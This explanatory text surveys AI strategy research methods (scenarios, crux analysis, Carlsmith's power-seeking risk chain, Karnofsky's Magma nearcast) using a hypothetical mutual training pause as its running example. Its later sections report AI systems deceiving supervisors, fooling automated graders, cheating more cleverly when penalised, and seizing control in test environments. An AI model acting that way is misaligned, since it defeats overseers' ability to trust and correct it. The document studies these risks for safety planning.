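# Research methods in AI strategy for mapping plausible futures

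## What AI strategy research tries to find out, and why evidence is scarce

AI strategy research studies how the development of advanced AI could unfold and which actions by companies, states and others would make the outcome better. It is mainly concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for instance by automating most scientific and technological work. Nobody can study such AI directly yet, so researchers borrow methods from economics, military planning and forecasting. The slides of the Future of Life Institute's *AGI strategy* open with a man called Bob, who heads a laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people). A strategy researcher would try to work out what Bob should do.

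A concrete version of Bob's problem is whether the leading AI developers should accept a mutual six-month delay. Each developer would stop training more capable models on condition that the others stop too, and all of them would spend the time making their systems safer.

This question gained practical importance in September 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Any of them could in theory slow down alone, but their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and to some extent on regulation because, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out, competition has driven much of the progress. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised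 not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors during the first 14 days after training. OpenAI, its main competitor, asked for common standards so that slower companies do not lose out. OpenAI says its own pause in September hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* A six-month mutual delay would last more than four times as long as Anthropic's six-week minimum and would bind all the leading developers.

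### One delay under two pictures of the future

Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, describes two frames for thinking about the arrival of transformative AI. People who take the "caution" frame expect the worst outcomes to come from rushing to build it. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst of the possible transitions, with systems pursuing their own objectives and sidelining or killing humanity. The second worst is a scramble in which states or coalitions that already have the technology try to outgrow one another, perhaps through war. Negotiated limits would be better, and the best transition would involve enough coordination to delay irreversible steps while people work out what future they want. People who take the "competition" frame care more about who leads the transition than how it happens, because the leading government or company could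 make many of the decisions that follow.

A six-month pause would allow time for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and for building some trust between rivals, but it would also give whoever did not sign six months to catch up. If the signatories lead the nearest outsider by nine months, they will be three months ahead when the pause ends. If they lead by four, they will be two months behind. Both figures assume that the outsider keeps its pace and was not mostly copying the leaders.

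An example with invented numbers shows how easily a delay can go from helpful to harmful. Suppose a catastrophe from misaligned AI counts as a loss of 100, and a badly governed outsider getting there first counts as a loss of 50. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a delay, *r* the fraction by which the delay cuts that chance, and *q* the amount by which it raises the outsider's chance of arriving first. The delay is worthwhile if 100 × *p* × *r* is greater than 50 × *q*. If it cuts the chance of catastrophe by a quarter and raises the outsider's chance by five percentage points, it adds an expected loss of 2.5 from the outsider. When *p* is 2 percent, the delay prevents an expected loss of only 0.5 from catastrophe and so does net harm, but when *p* is 40 percent, it prevents an expected loss of 10. The benefit and harm are equal when *p* is 10 percent.

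Unfortunately, informed people disagree most about *p*. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent. Opinions may have changed since 2021, but they would have to change a lot to all fall on the same side of the balance point.

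A higher *p* doesn't always favour the delay either. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14 days absurdly little. He compares this to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when it ought to stop. Someone who thinks six months is also far too short would dispute the value of *r*. If the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent and the delay cuts it by only a fiftieth, the saving is 1.8, again less than the cost. Such a small effect would call for a much longer stop, though the calculation alone might look like an argument for racing on.

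People can also combine the two frames. Someone motivated by caution may want to move fast now, so that one country gains a lead large enough to use for safety work later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), draws on both frames when he writes that not building AI could simply leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Karnofsky gives serious weight to both but worries that people will overrate the competition frame, partly because beating a villain is a more exciting project than avoiding a shared mistake. This seems a fair reason to distrust first reactions, though it does not settle whether to sign.

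### Why the usual evidence is missing

Most policies have precedents to study, but transformative AI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, counts the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Skill at predicting next year's AI test scores may not carry over to the more distant and vaguer question of when AI will match human general intelligence. The report also cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had already failed.

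Researchers also can't rehearse the event at full scale. They have no control group, as a drug trial would, because there is only one world and it will go through this transition once. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week pause are pilot studies of a sort, which could show what a company loses by pausing and perhaps how much safety work fits into a pause. But both were short and each company acted alone, so they provide little evidence of how rivals would behave over six months if each suspected that the next model would decide the contest.

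History is a limited guide to the future of AI. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected that rising productivity would make three hours a long day's work. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) remark in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that some of the commentators proved fairly accurate, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones. Precedents have a similar weakness. An arms-control treaty is the obvious comparison for a mutual delay in AI development, but it helps only if inspectors can observe a training run about as well as they can count missiles, which is one of the things a researcher would want to find out.

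Forecasts can change the behaviour they try to predict, because the people involved read them. Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation and became a target for the chip industry. Gordon Moore himself came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts about AGI to work the same way, with optimistic ones attracting money and talent that may bring AGI sooner. In the case of the delay, a respected forecast that one signatory will cheat gives the others a reason to cheat first. Estimates of the danger have the same problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. If he is right, any value for *p* is partly a guess about how people will respond to the danger.

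### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

A car insurer does not know which customers will crash, but she knows roughly how many will from records of millions of drivers. This is ordinary risk, so she can list her options, weight each consequence by its likelihood and choose the option with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues accept this procedure where the probabilities are based on measured frequencies or something else solid, as in much of engineering.

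They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the right models of how the main driving forces interact
- the probabilities of the key variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

Every item on the list applies to the mutual delay. People disagree about the model, specifically whether safety research advances with time or needs ever more capable AI systems to study, in which case a halt in training would slow the safety work as well. They disagree about probabilities, with survey answers below 5 and above 95 percent. They also disagree about how bad the outcomes would be. In the sum above, an outsider's victory counted as half as bad as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but someone else might count it as a tenth as bad, or just as bad.

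Lempert and colleagues also worry that contending parties will pick whatever subjective probabilities support the policy they already favour. They recommend asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. This kind of calculation can still answer that question, and the 10 percent balance point is an example. Most of their book, however, is about finding robust plans, which do acceptably well in many different futures even if they are best in none.

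Even under deep uncertainty, analysts can rule out many futures, because matter is conserved, national accounts have to balance, and successful technologies tend to spread in familiar patterns. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and capital investment have real predictive value. Analysts may therefore know a fair amount about the chips that companies will own in two years without agreeing on how likely the chips' possible effects are.

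### Plausible futures, forecasts and scenarios

A future is possible if no law of logic or nature rules it out. Plausibility is a stricter test. Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no currently available information refutes it. Calling a future probable is a different kind of claim because it assigns a likelihood.

The accord between the White House and six AI and technology companies is an example. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A delay that these auditors were already policing in 2025 is physically possible, but the dates rule it out. A delay that they police from the middle of 2027 is plausible but not necessarily probable, and the milestones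 that the White House listed do not include a delay of any length.

A forecast states how likely an event or value is, for example "there is a 10 percent chance that the three largest American developers all suspend training for six months before 2029". We can later check whether the event happened and, across many forecasts, whether events the forecaster gave a 10 percent chance happened about one time in ten. The forecast date can depend heavily on how the event is defined. Sarma and colleagues report a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for full automation of labour, although a newcomer could easily take these for the same event.

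A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, and it need not carry a probability. One might begin with a serious accident in March, followed by a hurried agreement to pause development in May. In September, a competitor that did not sign releases a stronger model while the signatories argue over whether to resume. Readers can check whether each event follows from the earlier ones and whether known facts rule the story out, but they cannot score it as they would a forecast. Lempert and colleagues accept a scenario that some readers find very unlikely, as long as nobody can prove it impossible.

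Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues would treat AGI forecasts the same way, as material for scenarios worth preparing for. Likelihood still matters, because a company cannot prepare for every plausible future and needs a rough sense of the odds to choose among them.

### What a hypothesis needs, and what makes a method tractable

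Researchers in this field mostly produce hypotheses. A hypothesis about a safe and beneficial future needs four parts: an outcome with a standard for judging whether it is good, the conditions the outcome requires, a path to it from the present, and an observation that would count against the hypothesis. One claim to which this applies is that a six-month mutual delay from mid-2027 would make a good outcome more likely.

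The outcome might be that, by the end of the delay, outside testers catch nine in ten of the faults that a separate team has planted in the companies' models, and no one outside the agreement has overtaken the signatories. People will argue about the standard. A standard that counts only safety leaves out the harm from medical treatments arriving six months late. Amodei has personal reasons to include that harm, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

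The claim holds only if the nearest outsider trails the signatories by well over six months, auditors can detect a secret training run, and safety work speeds up when staff and computers move to it. The steps might start with the accord's new auditors, followed by an agreed definition of a forbidden training run, and then a promise from competition authorities not to treat a joint halt as a cartel. The claim becomes doubtful if the testers catch no more planted faults after three months than at the start, or if an outsider releases a model as good as the signatories' best.

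Lempert and colleagues divide a long-term analysis along similar lines, into measures of success, uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, near-term actions, and the relationships among them. They then use a computer to search for plausible futures in which a favoured strategy fails. For AI, the available tests mostly cover only the intermediate steps. Models could pass every test that uses planted faults in 2027 and still go wrong later, when they are more capable.

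A method is tractable if it starts from information people already have, others can check its steps, and its result bears on a decision. Current work often falls short on the second condition. According to Sarma and colleagues, single teams or individuals build most of the influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. Forecasts can just as easily fail to bear on a decision. A decision-maker can do little with a 20 percent chance of some event without also knowing how their own choice would change it. Sarma and colleagues propose making forecasts conditional on different policies and deciding in advance which observations should prompt a rethink, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own.

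Analysts can estimate "How many months behind the signatories is the best outside developer?" by comparing published models. Others can repeat the comparison, and the answer bears directly on whether to sign. "Will the great powers behave wisely?" has none of these advantages. However, researchers may neglect important questions in favor of tractable ones. The length of the signatories' lead is easier to estimate than the difficulty of alignment, but it may well matter less.

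The Future of Life Institute's slides list some of the ways people explore AI futures, including single authors, expert workshops, data trends, pooled probability estimates and role-play. The table covers a similar range and includes disentanglement research, which splits a tangled strategic question into answerable parts, and nearcasting, which assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's.

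| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement research | A broad strategic question and the arguments around it | Smaller questions, including those whose answers would change the conclusion |
| Nearcasts and trends | Present-day AI systems, companies and measurements | Provisional advice for an early arrival; projected values with error ranges |
| One detailed scenario | A starting point and assumptions about causes | A dated story that exposes gaps and hidden assumptions |
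| A set of contrasting scenarios | The most important and uncertain driving forces | Several different futures against which to test a plan |
| Models of competing developers | Payoffs, capabilities and the cost of safety work | Conditions under which developers cut corners |
| Models of rival states | Options to race, pause or sabotage, and what each state can observe | Conditions under which an agreement holds or breaks |
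| Tabletop games | Players, roles and an unfolding situation | Decisions, misunderstandings and options that nobody had listed |
| Backcasting | A future that people judge safe and beneficial | Steps that would have to come before it |
| Comparing plans across futures | Candidate plans, many futures and measures of success | Plans that hold up widely, and the futures in which they fail |

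## Splitting a strategic question into parts that can be answered

Whether the leading AI developers should accept a six-month mutual delay depends on how fast outsiders catch up, what inspectors can detect, what competition law allows and how quickly safety research moves. No single expert knows all of this. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) used the term "disentanglement research" for the work of separating such questions in areas where researchers have not yet agreed on the basic concepts, questions or methods.

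Flynn considered splitting strategic questions into answerable parts the main bottleneck in AI strategy. A lawyer or an expert on Chinese politics can do little with "how should the world handle advanced AI?" until someone splits off a narrower question. He expected each success to create work for dozens or hundreds of other people. He had tried it himself and failed, and he couldn't explain how anyone does it. His best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

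Jade Leung, who commented on his draft, was more specific about what the work should produce. One of her three suggestions was to break a possible future into hypotheses that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that exactly one of them is true. For the delay, a researcher might ask whether the nearest outsider's pace would stay the same, fall or rise. It might fall because the outsider had been copying the leaders' newest models, or rise because staff and investors leave the paused companies. Each possibility gives the researcher something to look for, such as how many people resigned during earlier pauses.

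Ben Garfinkel, another commenter on the draft, wanted a list of the ways AI could plausibly develop, so that people could say a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. He thought this was hard partly because terms such as "AGI" were so vague that even prominent thinkers struggled to explain their views to one another.

Flynn has since marked the post "No longer endorsed". His advice to hold back most concrete policy proposals until the strategic picture was clearer has aged badly. He saw only three or four recommendations that governments could safely act on, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races. A reader replied that other people would write the policies in the meantime and gain influence by doing so. The White House accord supports this reader's point, since the companies have promised to hire auditors whether or not anyone has finished disentangling the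 question of what auditors should look for.

### Do neat lists misdescribe real institutions?

Another reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, doubted the value of exhaustive lists. If ten clever outsiders wrote a list of how medicine works, the reader argued, someone with years in the profession could refute it in minutes. Governments and AI companies are complicated too, so researchers might learn more by working inside them than by theorising.

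An outsider might list three things a developer could do about a proposed pause: stop training, keep training openly or keep training in secret. Anthropic's recent 14-day pledge doesn't fit this list well, because it restricts what the company does with a finished model. The outsider would have to file it under "keep training openly", which omits that restriction. An employee who knew how much the company's researchers rely on its own models would have been more likely to think of this option. This small test suggests that the objection that outsiders miss options is a good one when the list concerns what an organisation might do.

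Insider knowledge is less useful when the list concerns something no insider has experienced. Nobody has worked at a company where AI systems do nearly all the research, so a veteran employee can't say from experience whether capabilities would then grow steadily or jump. Insiders also have blind spots. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) recommends learning how an actor thinks and what its incentives are, while also looking at it from outside to find what it overlooks. Outsiders can reasonably draft the list, as long as people who know the institution correct it before anyone relies on it.

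### Splitting by actors and what they could do

Stein-Perlman starts with the actors that someone might be able to influence. For each, he asks what it could do, what it should do, what its incentives are and how to get it to act better. The answers go into a plan or, more ambitiously, a playbook that matches different plans to different observations about the world.

He lists many possible actions as a starting point. States can regulate, nationalise companies, fund research, disrupt projects abroad and make treaties. AI developers can coordinate with one another, open themselves to an outside auditor, merge, or commit to stopping their own work and helping a competitor.

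Suppose a researcher applies this to the second-placed developer in the mutual delay. The developer could sign, refuse, or sign on condition that auditors inspect the leader first. If the case for a delay is sound, it should sign and comply. But it may prefer to refuse, because a pause would keep it in second place just when it hoped to overtake the leader. Stein-Perlman's list includes a commitment to share the benefits of success, so the leader might offer its rival part of the profits from its next model. Lawyers and economists could then study whether such a contract would be legal and how large the share would have to be.

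Stein-Perlman admits that a list of familiar actions cannot contain a new one. The method also depends on facts that have little to do with the actors. For example, a researcher could know everything about a company's incentives and still not know whether six months of extra safety work would achieve anything.

### Splitting by cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. A researcher can look for one by asking two people who disagree what evidence would change their minds. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive to three cruxes.

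| Crux | Question | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will today's deep learning methods reach AGI with more computing power and data, or does AGI need new methods? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks |
| Diffusion | How quickly would AGI-level systems change the economy and society? | Perhaps nothing until far more capable systems exist, because current figures fit both fast and slow change |
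| Takeoff | Once AI matches people at key mental tasks, how fast will it improve further, and will anyone notice in time? | The share of AI research that AI systems carry out, though the best data are private to the developers |

Even good data on takeoff could be misleading. If new ideas become harder to find, developers might automate more and more of their research just to keep progress at the same rate.

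Different answers lead to the report's three archetypes. Scaling maximalists think current methods will suffice with small improvements and expect AI to speed up AI research, so they place AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs important new ideas, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, depending on how radical those ideas have to be. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for the technology, but they expect factories, regulators and organisations to adapt slowly, so they don't expect AI to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

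These archetypes leave out many of the twelve possible combinations of the positions Sarma and colleagues describe (two on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff). For example, someone might expect very rapid progress inside the laboratories but slow change everywhere else, which would leave outsiders with little warning. Sarma and colleagues recognise that many experts hold mixed views. A planner would therefore do better to keep the cruxes separate, and could also use them as the axes for a set of contrasting scenarios.

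A crux for a forecast is not always a crux for a decision. If the main danger comes from a model that has not yet left the laboratory, how fast ordinary businesses adopt AI hardly affects whether to sign the agreement to delay. How far the outsider is behind the signatories is not one of the three cruxes, but it could easily settle that decision.

*Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, starts from the choice between technical and non-technical work on AI and works back to the questions that affect it. Questions about the future affect this choice through three intermediate questions: whether controlling AI is the central problem, how much technical work other people will do anyway, and how well anyone can foresee what AI will look like. For instance, if AI takes a long time to arrive, industry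 will probably do more safety work, which makes an extra technical researcher less valuable. A researcher who can't explain how a question affects a choice in this way should probably study a different question.

### Splitting by a chain of probabilities

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this rule to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

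His argument concerns AI agents that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The table simplifies his six premises. Its last column shows what the final answer would be if only that row's figure rose by ten percentage points.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Final answer with ten points more |
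|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
| Some agents in use seek power and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
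| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

No single change of ten percentage points makes much difference, but changes in the same direction compound. If the first five figures all rise by ten points, the answer goes from about 5 percent to 12 percent. If they all fall by ten points, it drops to 1.8 percent. Two people who differ by only twenty points on each of these five premises could therefore disagree almost sevenfold about the risk.

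Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, later adjusted to about 4. Shah attributed the difference mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, but he considered the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

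People who reject the total can still use the chain to find which premises they dispute. Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40 percent, although he expects perfectly aligned agents to be very difficult to build. He reasons that developers may not need perfection if training strongly penalises visible power-seeking and the agents never meet situations that would trigger it. A critic who finds this too hopeful can raise that figure and keep the rest. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled can set both to 100 percent, which gives a total of 9.9 percent.

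Other researchers can also study some of the links without redoing the whole argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and examines the evidence for only some of them.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

The statistician Nate Silver once gave Donald Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, which multiplies out to less than 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied at most a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable at the start. The likelier mistake was in the estimates for the later stages, because a candidate who had passed the first four would have to be much stronger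 than Silver had assumed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, uses this example in *The multiple stage fallacy* to warn against making such estimates at all. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* points out that even someone who knows the probabilities should be conditional may not adjust them enough, because it is hard to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have happened.

Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that people are generally reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pulls the product down. Suppose an outcome requires ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance given the steps before it. The outcome then has about a 60 percent chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 90 percent will get about 35 percent.

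The main reply is that the multiplication is correct. When Yudkowsky criticised Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work, Kaufman answered that his probabilities had been conditional, though he hadn't made this clear enough. Carlsmith also argues that a direct guess, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many separate things have to happen. To check his numbers, he restates the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well.

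*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that arguments of the form "any of these could cause it" can err the other way, by making the total probability too high. If a disaster has five independent routes and each has a 5 percent chance, the total is about 23 percent. A forecaster who gives each route 10 percent, which still seems modest, will arrive at 41 percent.

A long chain of premises does not have to produce a low probability, but the errors people make mostly lower it. Carlsmith concedes that his total is too low in one respect, because AI could cause a catastrophe without every premise being true. For example, a developer might deploy dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. A sensible precaution is to write down a direct guess before multiplying, then look for the premise that explains the gap between the guess and the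 result.

### What argument maps add

A chain lists premises one after another, but one fact can affect several of them. If alignment turns out to be hard, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises all become more likely.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and two of the premises each have an 80 percent chance of being true if it is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. Each premise has a 50 percent chance overall, so a forecaster who treats them as unrelated will calculate a 25 percent chance that both are true. The correct figure is 34 percent, the average of 64 percent in the hard case and 4 percent in the easy one. After learning that the first premise is true, the forecaster should raise the probability of the second from 50 to 68 percent.

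An argument map shows such connections by giving each disputed claim a box and drawing arrows from it to the claims it affects. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published a report in 2022, mapped the debate about AI risk this way. The difficulty of alignment needs only one box, even if many conclusions depend on it. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, a map can also include several routes to the same outcome.

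A map with fifty boxes needs far more probabilities than Carlsmith's six, and people will have to guess most of them. It can also look complete when an important box is missing. A map may be most useful before anyone adds probabilities, when two people who disagree can follow the arrows back to the first box on which they differ.

### Choosing which parts to study now

Splitting strategic questions produces more questions than the field has people to study. Some strategy researchers would begin with the most urgent ones rather than the most important. They expect AI to take over much of the research and more people to join the field, so that later researchers could do a hundred times as much work on a question as anyone can today. Work done now would then add almost nothing, unless it informs a decision made before the extra help arrives or makes that help arrive sooner.

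On this view, researchers should ask now how early AI systems will affect companies and governments, which checks on power will stop working, and which early choices will be hard to undo. They can mostly leave questions about the ownership of distant galaxies or the legal rights of superintelligent agents to their better-equipped successors. Stein-Perlman makes a related argument for focusing on futures in which powerful AI arrives fairly soon, because people will have time to revise their plans if it arrives later.

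This ranking depends on how likely the later help is. If there is a 50 percent chance that later researchers will do a hundred times as much work on a question and a 50 percent chance that they will do none, work on it today keeps about half its value. The best question on a subject that could wait may easily be more than twice as valuable as the best one on a subject that can't, in which case it should still come first. If the chance of later help is 90 percent, today's work keeps only about a tenth of its value, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

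People disagree about how often anyone can be 90 percent sure that AI help will arrive in time. Doubters say that AI might become excellent at engineering long before it is any good at philosophy or strategy, that the best systems might be available only inside one company, or that a decision might come earlier than expected. Those who favour waiting reply that advanced AI will make some questions so easy that someone is almost bound to answer them, and that today's researchers could try to improve the odds, for instance by building AI tools for strategy research. They would still do a little work on the questions that can wait, in case the help never comes. Those who doubt the 90 percent figure would do more. If each doubling of the work on a question adds the same benefit, a question that later researchers have a 50 percent chance of taking over should get half as much work as an equally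 important one that can't wait.

The most urgent question about the mutual delay is probably whether an auditor could detect a secret training run. Signatories would need the answer before a delay began, and the companies will choose their auditors within months. How to share the wealth from transformative AI may matter more in the end, but waiting six months to answer that question would do little harm.

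## Reasoning from present-day AI with nearcasts and trends

An auditor looking for secret training runs in 2027 will probably deal with much the same chips, companies and training methods as exist now, so researchers can use present-day facts to study how to detect such runs. Researchers reason about the future from such facts in two main ways. In a nearcast, they assume that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's and work out what people should do. In an extrapolation, they take a measured quantity, such as the length of task AI systems can complete, and extend its past growth to a later date.

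The word "nearcast" comes from "nowcasting". For example, the polling site FiveThirtyEight used to estimate who would win an election if it were held today, which is easier than predicting who will win the real one. Similarly, it is easier to say what a company should do with transformative AI if the company, its rivals and its government resemble today's.

### Magma and its year of warning

In 2022 Karnofsky worked through a nearcast about Magma, a fictional AI company that he borrowed from an earlier scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He made these assumptions:

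- Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they could build transformative AI within about a year.
- They train it by human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, the model attempts many kinds of task, people approve or disapprove of what it does, and training makes the approved behaviour more likely.
- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one. It may have a large lead, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is.
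- Little else has changed. AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet fully automate science or make the economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. Researchers still understand little of what goes on inside a model.

Like the developers considering a mutual delay, Magma must weigh the benefit of more safety work against the risk that a less careful developer gets ahead. How much waiting reduces the total risk depends on how soon a rival might deploy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Magma's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed today, and each month of safety work cuts that chance by a tenth. A careless rival's system would have a 50 percent chance. If the probability that the rival has deployed first rises by one percentage point a month, Magma should wait 13 months, which reduces the total risk from 20 to about 11 percent. If it rises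 by five points a month, Magma should wait only two months, and the total risk barely falls.

### What Karnofsky would have Magma do

Karnofsky's plan for alignment combines many partial measures. Magma would penalise misbehaviour especially heavily when it was hard to detect, have AI systems check one another, and run intense and randomised audits. In one audit, testers give a system a chance to seize control of a simulated environment and see whether it does. Magma could also reward some systems for producing plans that people approve of, whatever the results, so that they would gain less by faking them. Karnofsky concluded that the risk from misaligned AI is serious, and that taking it more seriously would probably reduce it.

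To analyze deployment, he added an imaginary international agency that monitors AI projects. Magma's best uses for a system it trusted would be largely protective, such as aligning more capable systems, improving computer security and helping the agency deal with dangerous projects elsewhere.

Critics of this plan doubted that a small chance of being caught would do much to discourage deception. Supervisors would also have to tell easily caught deception from the well-hidden kind and avoid punishing honest behaviour by mistake. Otherwise the AI might learn what its supervisors fail to notice.

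The critics also argued that the most careful company might not produce the safest AI, because alignment depends partly on luck. Suppose Magma has a 10 percent chance of producing a well-aligned system and its rival has a 4 percent chance. If Magma's tests are good, they will usually show that its system has failed, and the rival's untested system will then be more likely to be well aligned. Magma would therefore want the companies to agree in advance to deploy whichever system turns out to be best aligned. The original plan gave less attention to this option, and the critics raised it because the plan's assumptions were specific enough to dispute.

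### Why assume that so little changes?

Karnofsky gave three arguments for nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. A nearcast gives researchers a starting point for asking how the real future will differ and whether the difference changes their advice. It also directs attention to an early arrival of transformative AI, when people would have the least time to react and would benefit most from having thought ahead. And if researchers repeat the exercise every few years, they can see how their advice changes as the world does. He didn't consider this feedback good, but the field has little else to learn from.

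His main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the knowledge we trust came from observation and experiment, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. He still thought the work was worth doing, partly because past futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions and might have done better if they had. A forecaster can reasonably predict a warmer world in several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. A nearcaster likewise has to judge which details of the story matter and which only make it concrete.

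The assumptions themselves are also a problem. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it does today, the transition must be very sudden. Karnofsky expected it to be faster than most people imagine, but not that fast. He kept the assumption because one large decision, whether to deploy a very powerful system, is easier to think about than twenty smaller ones in a row. This seems reasonable for a first attempt, but it makes the nearcast least reliable on anything that would change gradually beforehand, such as laws and public opinion.

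### Magma's assumptions at the end of 2026

Four years later, the assumption about training is partly right. Developers still train models by trial and error, but a computer now often gives the approval. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The worry that a model will deceive its supervisor still largely applies, because a model can also fool an automatic grader. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who co-invented training by human feedback, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This supports the critics who doubted Karnofsky's heavy penalties.

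American developers appear to have less room for delay than Magma. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Chinese developers were about seven months behind the best American models. A six-month pause would leave about one month of that lead, and a 24-month delay would put the Americans well behind. The Americans have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger, but theft of a training method could close it quickly.

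No American company seems to have anything like Magma's lead over the others, so a delay would have to come by Karnofsky's other route, in which the closest competitors are equally cautious. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, so this is still possible.

Developers have so far paused for much less time than Magma could. The six weeks that Anthropic promised in November are about a quarter of Magma's shortest delay and a seventeenth of its longest. OpenAI released a new system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, on 17 November, less than three months after its September pause. That date comes from *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, and doesn't show when training restarted. Anthropic also finished training an unreleased model in September or October, at about the time its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

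These short pauses don't prove that longer ones were impossible. A company might resume after six weeks because it fears a rival, because its investors are impatient, or because it has run out of useful safety work. Only the first reason would contradict Karnofsky's assumption about competitors.

The hardest assumption to check is that Magma's leaders know how close they are. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found the company's models' scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff using the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as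 productive.

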